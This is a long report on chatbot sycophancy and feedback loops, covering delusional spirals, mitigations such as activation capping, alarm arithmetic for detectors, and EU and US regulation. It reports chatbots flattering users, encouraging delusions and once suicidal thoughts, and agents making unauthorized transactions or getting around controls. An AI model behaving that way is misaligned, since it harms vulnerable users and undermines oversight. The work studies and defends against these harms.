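Walsh puts the number of consultants at 72, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts it at 244. The figures may count different groups, such as everyone who took part and those who challenged the model. The classification of tactics also doesn't show how persuasive they were, and Walsh doesn't say how often consultants accepted a wrong recommendation. GPT-4 is an early model by now. A model that is right should keep its answer when a user objects, so standing firm isn't always a fault.

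### Advice to executives and other leaders

In an experiment reported in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia, consulted either ChatGPT or their peers, and then forecast it again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

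The evidence for the shift in optimism is stronger than the evidence on accuracy. Everyone forecast the same share, so accuracy depended on a single outcome. If Nvidia's price had risen far enough, the optimists' forecasts would have been more accurate. The experiment also covered only one round of advice.

Comparable evidence on generals and heads of government is scarce. An essay on the news site ArcaMax argues that a general who asks about a division's readiness, or a health official who asks about a new pathogen, could make a dangerous decision if AI flatters them with the answer they hoped for. The essay gives no data on actual cases. There are better figures on the use of AI advice in business. TechTarget cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders, in which 60 per cent of executives regularly used AI to support decisions.

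### Choices that train the next recommendation

Recommender systems create a larger version of the loop because companies train them on choices that earlier recommendations have influenced. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation by Ensign and colleagues of software that sends police to the district with the most predicted crime. In a simplified version, two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the records happen to show 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. Each day the software sends the patrol to the first district, where officers record 5 offences, and nobody records any in the second. After ten days the records show 61 offences in the first district and 10 in the second, even though both have the same amount of crime.

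In a theoretical study by Jiang and colleagues, included in Pedreschi and colleagues' review, users' interests narrowed quickly even when the recommender predicted them perfectly. Adding randomness to people's choices and enlarging the pool of items slowed the narrowing.

Evidence from real platforms is more mixed, and recommendations can make people more similar or push them apart. On a music service, people who received recommendations bought more, and their purchases became more alike. On YouTube, recommendations could contribute to political polarization, but mainly through preferences users already had. Pedreschi and colleagues found only a handful of studies that examine the loop itself. The available data typically record what users chose, but not what the system showed them first or how often the company retrained it.

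### Narrowing in ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues, who proved the lock-in theorem, looked for a similar loop between ChatGPT and its users. They used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They tested whether the ideas in users' messages became less diverse over time, and whether the trend in diversity turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which would have been trained on more recent human data.

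A language model extracted the concepts from the messages, and the researchers arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad themes near the trunk. Their main measure of diversity is

D = 1 − log(average of T/t) / log T

where T is the size of the whole tree and t is the size of the smallest branch that contains both of two concepts picked at random. If the concepts have nothing in common, t equals T and D is 1. If they are all identical, D is 0. In a tree of a million concepts, a set in which every pair fits into a branch of a thousand has a diversity of 0.5.

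Qiu and colleagues concentrated on concepts from morality, politics and religion. Over the year, diversity on these topics fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5, the cheaper model. The results at version switches were more consistent, as the trend bent downwards at all three switches for which they had data. They also analysed the most active 1 per cent of users, controlling for who was writing. All six measures of diversity pointed downwards after a switch, but only two, neither of them the main measure, did so by more than chance could readily explain. The six measures come from the same users and overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

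Slow changes in the world can't easily explain a trend that bends on the day of a switch to a new version, but the cause may still be something other than feedback. The new version may be better at certain tasks, for example, so people may bring it more of those. The measure is also based on what people wrote about, and someone can write about fewer subjects without changing their opinions. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and can't yet explain the drops.

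### A pull towards the middle

Shared models might also moderate people's views. The best evidence for this is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, an experiment with 30 kinds of decision in which a flattering chatbot moved people away from their first leanings. Participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a stranger a little or a lot of their $3. They then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The experiment measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

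The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet the gap shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. The gap was about the same with a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic as with no chatbot. Participants also became slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer, which suggests that the chatbot's information had more effect than its flattery. People who used AI at least weekly moved further towards the middle than those who used it less often.

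Each participant discussed a decision only once, with a few dollars at stake, so the experiment tested a single pass through the loop. Its result is still evidence against the assumption that a flattering adviser must make people more extreme, and it covered a far wider range of tasks than the experiments that found the opposite.

### A user who could harm many people

Recursive amplification could contribute to a catastrophe if it strengthened the intention to harm large numbers of people in someone able to do so, or helped someone with that intention find the means. Lawsuits allege that chatbots encouraged individual killings, but mass harm would also require skill, materials and time.

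The risk of mass harm from such a loop depends as much on how many users can find the means as on how many form the intention. If the loop led one in a million of 800 million users to intend mass harm each year, that would be 800 people. If one in 10,000 of them could find the means, there would be one capable attacker about every twelve years, and if one in 100 could, there would be eight a year. These rates are all invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

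Flattery may even hinder an attacker. ChatGPT falsely persuaded Brooks that he had broken the world's encryption, and an equally agreeable assistant might persuade a would-be attacker that a faulty weapon would work. Agents weaken this protection because they can run tests and use the failures to correct the plan, without challenging the user's reasons for it.

### A leader with an agreeable adviser

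A head of government needs no technical skill to do great damage, because other people carry out the orders, so a single user's error could be enough. The TechTarget article adds that leaders value AI assistants as a private place to try out arguments before colleagues hear them. An agreeable assistant can turn a leader's first preference into a polished recommendation, and colleagues never see how weak it was at the start.

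Advisers flattered leaders long before chatbots existed, and a chatbot has no career to protect. Most large decisions also involve many people. The experiment with executives suggests that talking to others helps, since forecasts improved among those who talked to peers and got worse among those who used ChatGPT. The danger is greatest where the assistant replaces those conversations. It also grows if advisers prepare their briefings with the same model, because their agreement would then be no more independent than that of Brooks's friends, who had read ChatGPT's replies. How often either happens in a cabinet or a military headquarters is unknown.

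### Many people moved the same way

Flattery alone is unlikely to shift a whole population, because it pushes people with opposite views in opposite directions. To move everyone the same way, a model must be biased in one direction whatever the user thinks. Chen, of the Darden School of Business, found such a bias in language models' forecasts of share returns. The forecasts were too optimistic and projected recent trends too far ahead, and rewording the prompts did little to correct them. The executives who used ChatGPT shifted their Nvidia forecasts in the same direction.

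A shared bias matters because averaging many people's estimates cancels most of their independent error but none of the error they share. If 10,000 people make estimates that are each typically off by 20 points, and their errors are independent, the average is typically off by only 0.2 points. If a tenth of the variance in each person's error comes from a model they all consulted, the average is typically off by about 6.3 points, and asking more people barely improves it.

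The pull towards the middle is therefore a reason to worry less about extremism, but not about shared mistakes. When people's choices move closer together after they talk to the same model, the choices improve only if the model is roughly right. In markets, a shared mistake could even look correct. If enough investors followed forecasts that projected upward trends too far, their buying would raise the price, and the next forecast would project that rise forward.

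People use different models and other sources, and prices and events supply outside evidence, so a loop is harder to sustain across a whole population. The narrowing in WildChat was also patchy. The clearest illustration of the danger is modest. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a traffic simulation by Cornacchia and colleagues in which navigation services could lengthen journeys and raise emissions once the share of drivers using them passed a threshold. Directions that were sensible for each driver sent too many of them down the same roads. Drivers can see a traffic jam, but a shared error about a bank's solvency or the risk from a new virus could spread much further before anyone noticed it.

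## Design measures that limit a loop

Developers can make each reply add less to an idea, reduce the influence of earlier replies on later ones, bring in outside information, or slow the exchange down. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried versions of all four since 2025. Their published results mostly measure how well a chatbot's replies meet the company's own standards, and don't measure what users went on to believe or do.

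### Training a model to add less

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes one way to train against sycophancy. The company took a million conversations with Claude, found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, and had a Claude model grade them for sycophancy. The model rated 9 per cent of them sycophantic, but the rate was 25 per cent for conversations about relationships and 38 per cent for those about spirituality. Sycophancy was twice as common in conversations where the user pushed back.

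Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships with the same kinds of pushback, such as a flood of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies for each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's written principles. One of Anthropic's examples of sycophancy is replying that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call", which is close to what the baker's chatbot told her.

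Anthropic and OpenAI have each posted results for earlier rounds of training. Anthropic's post on users' well-being compared its models using tests from November 2025, and OpenAI reported on an update to GPT-5 in October 2025.

| Models compared | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 models and the older Claude Opus 4.1 | One Claude model plays the user over dozens of exchanges, and another grades the replies | Scores for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions 70–85% lower |
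| GPT-5 after and before the update | Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations | 92% acceptable, up from 27% |
| GPT-5 after and before the update | Estimate from ChatGPT's recent mental-health conversations | 65% fewer unacceptable replies |
| Updated GPT-5 and GPT-4o | Clinicians' ratings of 677 replies | 39% fewer unacceptable replies |

The update looks most effective in the automated test, where unacceptable results fell from 73 to 8 per cent. But OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to draw bad replies. If a test consists of cases that one model handles badly, a later model will tend to look better. The clinicians' ratings don't rely on an automated grader, but pairs of clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Kirgis and colleagues point out that, apart from a few company reports, little is known about how chatbots behave across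 hundreds of millions of users.

Even a large average improvement may leave the most trusting users in a growing loop. In the earlier example, a chatbot overstates by half and a user takes up 80 per cent of what she reads, which gives a gain of 1.2. If training cuts the overstatement by 70 per cent, the gain falls to 1.15 × 0.8 = 0.92, and the exaggeration dies out. For a user who takes up 95 per cent, the gain is still 1.09, so the exaggeration keeps growing. The companies' scores don't measure this kind of overstatement, so we can't use them to identify which users have a gain above 1.

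### How a chatbot should disagree

When a chatbot stops agreeing with a user, flatly contradicting them often fails. Mehta and colleagues cite work on the psychotherapy of delusions that advises therapists not to contradict patients reflexively, because doing so can provoke resistance. OpenAI's October post includes an example of a good reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. In it, the chatbot takes the fear seriously, says clearly that no aircraft can do this, offers exercises to calm him, and suggests talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor.

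This answer rejects the belief without debating each piece of evidence for it. It also includes "Let's keep talking", which may comfort someone in a panic but prolongs the conversation. OpenAI gives no evidence on how such answers affect users' beliefs. Mehta and colleagues modelled only messages that endorse delusions and leave the effect of refusals and corrections to later research.

Disagreement also has a downside for people with sound but unusual ideas. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more than its other models, and found in testing that this could feel excessive. OpenAI acknowledged in January 2026 that ChatGPT still gave unnecessary refusals and preachy responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. Safety and helpfulness therefore don't always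 conflict, but a model that rarely refuses may still judge unusual ideas unfairly.

Asking for evidence hinders good ideas less than discouraging them does. If the baker's chatbot had asked how many loaves she had sold, a baker with a full order book could have answered in one line, and only a baker without sales to support her plan would have been delayed.

### Holding the model's character steady

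A model can drift from its usual character during a long conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this drift in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They had three openly available models play 275 roles, such as jester, consultant and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The difference between the default assistant's average and the average across the roles is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it shows how far the model has moved from its usual character.

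Coding and practical questions kept the models' behavior stable, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own workings made it drift. When the researchers pushed models far in the direction of that drift, the replies often became mystical and theatrical, rather like the writings about spirals and awakening that users have posted online.

*Activation capping* limits how far one component of a model's activations can drift. If that component normally ranged from 8 to 12 and fell to 5 during a reply, capping would raise it to 8 and leave the other components unchanged. It does nothing while the component is within its normal range. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

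Lu and colleagues report that capping reduces harmful or bizarre replies without making the models less capable, but they tested it on models much smaller and older than today's leading ones. Only someone with access to a model's internals can apply it. A capped model would probably also be worse at collaborative fiction, since playing a ghost well requires leaving the assistant's range.

### What became of GPT-4o

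OpenAI went further and replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored the older model for paying subscribers after an outcry (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) says these users wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with 15 days' notice.

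By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, but out of 800 million users that would be 800,000 people, some of them deeply attached to it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes their efforts to replace it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model stayed available through the API, so a home-made companion could run on the same model without ChatGPT's break reminders or crisis notices.

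OpenAI says the complaints shaped its next models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a "Friendly" style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Anthropic believes warmth and sycophancy are partly linked. If so, turning up the warmth may also raise the loop gain. OpenAI's announcement includes no sycophancy scores for the different settings.

### Fresh contexts and selective memory

A new chat removes the model's earlier claims from its context, unless stored memory puts them back. It doesn't change the user's belief, and she may begin by explaining the theory again. The statistical model of the donated chat logs can't show how much a fresh start helps, because it assumes that all influence ends when a new conversation begins. The best indirect evidence comes from the single-answer tests in which a user's profile increased inappropriate agreement. Leaving out the profile would avoid that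 increase, but users would have to repeat facts about their health, work or family.

Forgetting can also erase warning signs. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a narrower kind of memory called a *safety summary*. A model trained for the task writes a short factual note when a conversation raises a serious safety concern. ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only if a related concern comes up.

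With GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, and a 50 per cent improvement could be a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90 per cent. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

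The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistake in a note could carry over into the user's later chats. They also cover only self-harm and harm to others, so if a man spent three weeks on a false theory of numbers, the next conversation would have no note about it.

### Recovering from a bad answer

To recover within a conversation, a model has to contradict its earlier messages, and in the donated logs the strongest influence was the chatbot's on its own later messages. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after sending a harmful message, as well as whether they avoid sending one. They note that other researchers are trying to make models more self-consistent, which could make recovery harder.

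Their equations suggest that after a long delusional run by an average chatbot, one sober message lowers the chance that its next message is delusional from 81 to 62 per cent, two to 44 per cent and five to 18 per cent. These figures are subject to the same doubts about cause and effect in the logs, but they imply that a chatbot could easily become delusional again after a single sober message.

Anthropic tests recovery by *prefilling*, in which a model receives part of a real conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10 per cent of the conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 per cent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent. Yet all three had scored far better than Opus 4.1 in tests that started from scratch, so a model that seldom starts a spiral may still continue one already under way. Anthropic did not select conversations that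 had gone wrong, so some may have needed little correction, and the low rates may exaggerate the problem.

Recovery was much better in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 4.1. Danger may be easier to recognize in these conversations than in ones full of praise. In 2025, OpenAI also said that long conversations were a weak point of its safeguards. That October, it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide.

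Anthropic's newer models are also less sycophantic. The company gave them conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic, and on relationship questions Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't attribute the drop to its new training data, because many other things changed between the two models. Progress since then looks slower, at least on broader measures. In the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic reports that the model's responses on user well-being were similar to those of previous models.

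### Evidence from outside the conversation

When a chatbot can search for evidence, the wording of its searches affects what it finds. If a user plans to open a bread stall, searching for "demand for artisan bread" will bring up articles about demand, but searching for "average weekly sales of a new market stall" might bring up a figure that shows the plan is unworkable. In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), limiting the chatbot to true but selected facts reduced spirals without eliminating them, and so did warning users.

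A second model that has not seen the conversation can check an idea without being swayed by the conversation's history. Users can get a similar check in a few minutes by asking in several fresh chats, as Ghosh and colleagues propose, though they have tested this only mathematically. The question still has to allow for a negative answer, which Allan Brooks's first question to Gemini did not. Two models may also make the same mistake.

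Another person can notice things that no model sees, such as a friend who has stopped sleeping. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional way to involve one:

1. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring finds talk of self-harm that suggests a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
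3. Trained staff review the case, with the aim of finishing within an hour.
4. If they share the concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short notice with the general reason and no transcript.

The user gives up some privacy to the reviewers but keeps the details from the friend. OpenAI published no results when it launched the feature. Users can remove their contact at any time, and someone who has come to distrust his family may do so. The feature covers only self-harm, so Brooks's family would have received no alert while he was writing to security agencies.

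Claude has a simpler measure. A small model scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with helplines when it finds them. But referrals to professionals don't work for everyone. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, some people said they had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional.

### Slowing down or stopping

The chatbots in the donated logs had no way to "tap the brakes", according to Stanford's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’*. OpenAI has since added reminders to take a break during long sessions. A reminder can appear based on time alone, so it can reach a user who shows no distress. But it is easy to dismiss, and OpenAI has given no figures on how many people stop when they see one.

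A firm limit on session length would be harder to ignore, but it would also cut off people doing long, ordinary work. A limit doesn't contain a loop if users can pay to get past it, as Brooks did with his subscription.

OpenAI also routes some sensitive conversations to safer models. The new model may be less sycophantic, but if it reads the same history, it may respond in a similar way, as other companies' models did when given excerpts from Brooks's conversation. Routing may therefore work better if the new model gets a summary that separates what the user observed from what the chatbot added. OpenAI hasn't reported the effects of routing and retraining separately.

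Any automatic switch will sometimes activate by mistake. Mehta and colleagues warn that systems that label delusions may misclassify religious, fictional or joking statements as delusions and trigger inappropriate interventions. They consider their own labelling method too inaccurate for automated enforcement.

Ending the conversation is the most drastic option. Anthropic tested this with simulated users for Claude Opus 4, but as part of an assessment of the model's welfare, not the user's. For someone who treats a chatbot as a partner or an only friend, a sudden ending could feel like abandonment when they are most vulnerable. With OpenAI's *safe completions*, a softer alternative to outright refusal, the model helps as far as it safely can, perhaps with a partial or general answer. In a spiral, it might decline to write another chapter of the user's theory but still help him write to his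 brother.

### Asking before an agent acts

When an agent can spend money or send messages, a confirmation step gives the user a chance to stop it. But approval can become a habit, as it did for the surveyed developers, who often approved actions without looking closely. Users would probably check requests more carefully if the agent asked only before actions that are costly or hard to reverse.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make unauthorized transactions, lose data or get around controls. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI monitors Astra for such behaviour whenever it uses tools. It cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove the model is reliable.

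These results concern agents that go beyond what the user wants, but in an amplifying loop the user wants the action. The baker would have confirmed the flour contract and the oven lease because she believed the figure of 200 loaves. A useful confirmation step would show her where that figure came from, or hold the contract for two days so that she could take forty loaves to market first. A spending cap would also help if she had set it before the conversation, when the loop had not yet affected her judgement. All of these measures would also delay good plans.

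### One conversation, turn by turn

In an invented case, a man who lives alone notices that his electricity meter reading has ended in 7 for three days in a row. He asks a chatbot what that might mean.

| Turn | How the conversation escalates | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chatbot calls the sevens a pattern worth watching | Training: it explains that three readings in a row share a last digit about once in 100 times |
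| 9 | He wonders if the energy company is signalling to him, and the chatbot lists ways it could | Training and a steady character: it asks what else could explain the readings |
| 20 | He asks if he is imagining this, and the chatbot cites its own list to reassure him that he isn't | Recovery: it withdraws the list. Second opinion: another model sees only the readings |
| 45 | At 2 a.m. he writes that engineers are watching him and that he no longer answers his sister's calls | Routing to a safer model, a break reminder, and encouragement to ring his sister |
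| Next day, new chat | Memory supplies the "fact" that the company contacts him through the meter | Selective memory: the note records this as his belief, or leaves it out |
| Later that day | He tells an agent to cancel his electricity contract and give notice on his flat | Confirmation, with a delay before the notice goes out |

The early measures are the easiest for him to accept, because at turn 1 he has no theory to defend. But they can't depend on detecting distress, because he has only asked about his meter. Au Yeung and colleagues describe the first three turns of a typical spiral as an everyday task that builds trust, perhaps with some loneliness or curiosity.

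By turn 45 the signs are clear enough to trigger routing to a safer model, but that model would still have the previous 44 turns in its context. The man is frightened and may not want to take a break. Trusted Contact and the safety summaries would do nothing, because he has not mentioned harming himself or anyone else. At the last step he would probably confirm both actions. The delay would help more than asking him to confirm, because it gives his sister or his landlord time to ring him.

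The baker would trigger few of these measures, because she is cheerful, threatens nobody and resigns long before a break reminder would appear. A plainer first reply or a few days' wait before she handed in her notice could have helped her.

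## Records, monitoring and rules that make a loop reviewable

A company reviewer who read any single message from the baker's conversation on its own would have found little wrong with it. People ask for business plans and loan applications every day, and a chatbot may reasonably write them. But the chatbot made up the figure of 200 loaves in one reply and treated it as evidence in later ones, which a reviewer could discover only by reading the conversation from the beginning.

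A reviewer who compares each reply only with the one before it can miss a large overall change. If each reply overstates the previous one by 20 per cent, every step looks small, but after ten replies the claim is about six times its original size.

The spacing of messages matters too, because their influence builds up and fades. According to Mehta and colleagues' estimates of how a chatbot's replies affect its later ones, five delusional replies in a row multiply the odds that the next will be delusional by about 20. If the five are spaced twenty replies apart, the odds just after the last one are multiplied by only about 2.6. A reviewer who knows only the number of delusional replies can't tell these cases apart.

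### What to keep, and who can see it

Take the man who thought his energy company was signalling to him through his meter. Someone who wanted to reconstruct what happened would need four kinds of record:

- The transcript, with times. It shows that the chatbot listed the ways a company could signal before he had asked whether he was imagining things.
- Changes to memory. Without them, his new chat the next day seems to start from a belief that came from nowhere.
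- Actions. If an agent cancelled his electricity contract, the record should include the instruction, the confirmation and the time between them.
- Warnings. A reviewer needs to know which alarms went off, what the system did about them, and whether he dismissed a reminder.

The record should also identify the version of the model, because a company can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing its name.

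Different people could use this record in different ways.

| Who | What they need to see | What they can do | Their main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Everything, including stored notes | Correct a note, delete a memory, show the record to someone else | Reads it with the beliefs the loop has produced |
| A trusted contact | A short notice, and whatever the user shares | Ring, visit, bring outside evidence | May find the chatbot's replies convincing too |
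| A company reviewer | The flagged conversation and what led up to it | Withdraw a false claim, pause an agent, offer help | Works for the company that made the chatbot |
| An outside auditor | A sample of records, flagged and unflagged | Check the company's figures and publish the results | Usually arrives too late to help that user |

### The arithmetic of alarms

Nobody can read every conversation, so a company needs an automatic detector to choose which ones a person should look at. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is escalating, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, the results would be:

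| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not escalating | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,089 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 8 per cent. Catching the ten missed cases as well would raise that only to 100 of 1,099, or 9 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent instead would raise it to 47 per cent. These rates are invented, but the assumed 1 case in 1,000 is not far from the 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude that had severe potential for reality distortion.

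A detector that judges each message separately also has many chances to be wrong in a long conversation. Suppose it flags 5 per cent of messages in ordinary conversations and 30 per cent in escalating ones. If one flag is enough to raise an alarm, 64 per cent of ordinary 20-message conversations will raise one. Requiring at least five flags in 20 messages reduces that to about 0.26 per cent and still catches 76 per cent of escalating conversations. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is escalating, about 23 per cent of alarms under the five-flag rule are correct.

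This calculation treats the flags as independent, but in practice they cluster. A novelist who spends an evening writing a paranoid character may get 15 flags in 20 messages. A detector that also measured change would handle her case better, because her fiction may be just as paranoid at the start as at the end, while the man's messages about his meter went from curiosity to fear. It would still miss a loop spread over several short conversations unless it could compare them.

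Missed cases are also hard to audit. In the table, the ten missed conversations are among 98,911 that raised no alarm. An auditor would have to read almost 10,000 of these, chosen at random, to expect to find one. An auditor who reads only flagged conversations can count the false alarms but not the misses.

### When a person steps in

Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms. If they confirm 90 per cent of the real cases and 5 per cent of the others, about 131 of the 1,089 alarms remain, and 81 of those (62 per cent) are right. But nine more real cases are missed. Real reviewers may do worse, since even clinicians often disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was acceptable.

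At these rates, a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 109,000 alarms a day. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 2,270 people working eight-hour days.

The response should therefore depend on how reliable the alarm is. If an alarm is right 8 per cent of the time, the chatbot can still ask the man what his sister thinks about the meter, because the question does no harm if the alarm is false. Such an alarm isn't reliable enough to justify calling his sister, still less the police, who shot and killed Alex Taylor after his father had asked them for help. Before either call, someone should read the conversation and, where there is time, speak to the user.

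The Stanford researchers who studied the donated logs suggest that developers add filters to flag potentially harmful uses. They also want lawmakers to treat the alignment of chatbots as a public-health issue. They call for standards for flagging sensitive conversations, more openness about how companies tune their models for safety, and clear rules for escalating cases in which a user shows tendencies towards self-harm or violence. The man with the meter threatened nobody, so such rules would need a separate provision to cover him.

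### The EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's main law on AI, mentions feedback loops by name. It requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to remove, or at least minimize, the risk that biased outputs will affect the systems' later inputs. Developers must also take measures against any such loops that remain.

*Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide to the EU AI Act, gives the example of software that helps to select job applicants. If the software is biased against one group, fewer people from that group get jobs, and the bias grows if the developer retrains the software on those hiring decisions. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats such a loop as a distribution shift that the system itself causes. Distribution shift is a technical fault in which the data a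 system receives in use no longer resemble its training data.

The baker's loop fits this description well, since the chatbot's earlier replies became part of its later input. But the duty applies only to systems that continue to learn, and her chatbot's parameters never changed. Whether a chatbot with a memory "continues to learn" is debatable.

Her chatbot probably isn't high-risk anyway. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system is high-risk if it serves a purpose on a separate list, or if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work, unless it profiles people. The company makes this judgement itself and must document it for the authorities.

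The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. It doesn't require a full transcript, and it sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biological features. Those records must include the times of use, the database consulted, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the match.

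The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

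Awareness may not be enough, given the experiment in which warning labels changed people's opinion of a chatbot but not its influence on them. The system may also have shaped the overseer's own judgment. A recruiter who has used the same selection software for a year may have learned from it what a good applicant looks like, much as people in the experiment with faces took on the network's bias. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions for police and border control.

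None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

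Makers of ordinary chatbots already have one duty. Since 2 August 2026, they must ensure that users know from the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The notice may stop people from mistaking AI for a person, but it wouldn't have helped the baker, who knew she was talking to software but didn't know where the 200 loaves came from.

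### Laws on companion chatbots

Two American states have laws on companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. A general chatbot does these things but also keeps people company, so the law may well cover it.

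New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. Its duty on self-harm is in *Section 1701* (New York State Senate, 2025), and its duty to notify users is in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025). The lawyer Adine Mitrani describes the penalties in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | If a reasonable person could be misled; always for known minors | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours after that |
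| Reminder to take a break | Every three hours, for known minors | None |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol, including referral to crisis services | A protocol to detect such messages and refer the user to crisis services |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

Neither state's duties depend on whether a user is losing touch with reality. If New York's law covered ChatGPT, a New Yorker who used it for ten hours a day, as Allan Brooks did, would see four reminders a day that he was not talking to a human. Brooks already knew that, and the reminders would not have addressed his mistake, which was about mathematics.

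From July 2027, companies in California must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they follow. The law bars personal information from these reports, which protects users but also means that nobody can use the reports to review a conversation. The totals will also be hard to interpret, because a rise in referrals could mean that more users are in danger, that the company's detector is catching more of them, or that it is raising more false alarms.

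The most direct official demand about delusions came in December 2025, when attorneys general from dozens of US states and territories wrote to large AI companies asking them to deal with sycophantic and delusional outputs. Their requests included independent audits and notices to users who had received such outputs. The letter is not a law, but the attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer-protection laws. False alarms would be a problem for the notices, because a company that used the detector in the table and notified everyone it flagged would wrongly alert about eleven users for every one it rightly warned.

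China has gone further, with rules on human-like interactive services that took effect in July 2026. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that the rules prohibit companies from engineering emotional dependence. Major platforms responded by removing their companion features, which cut millions of users off from their existing conversations. Removing a feature may be cheaper for a company than proving that it doesn't cause dependence, so a rule against one harmful design can also end harmless uses.

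### The cost to privacy

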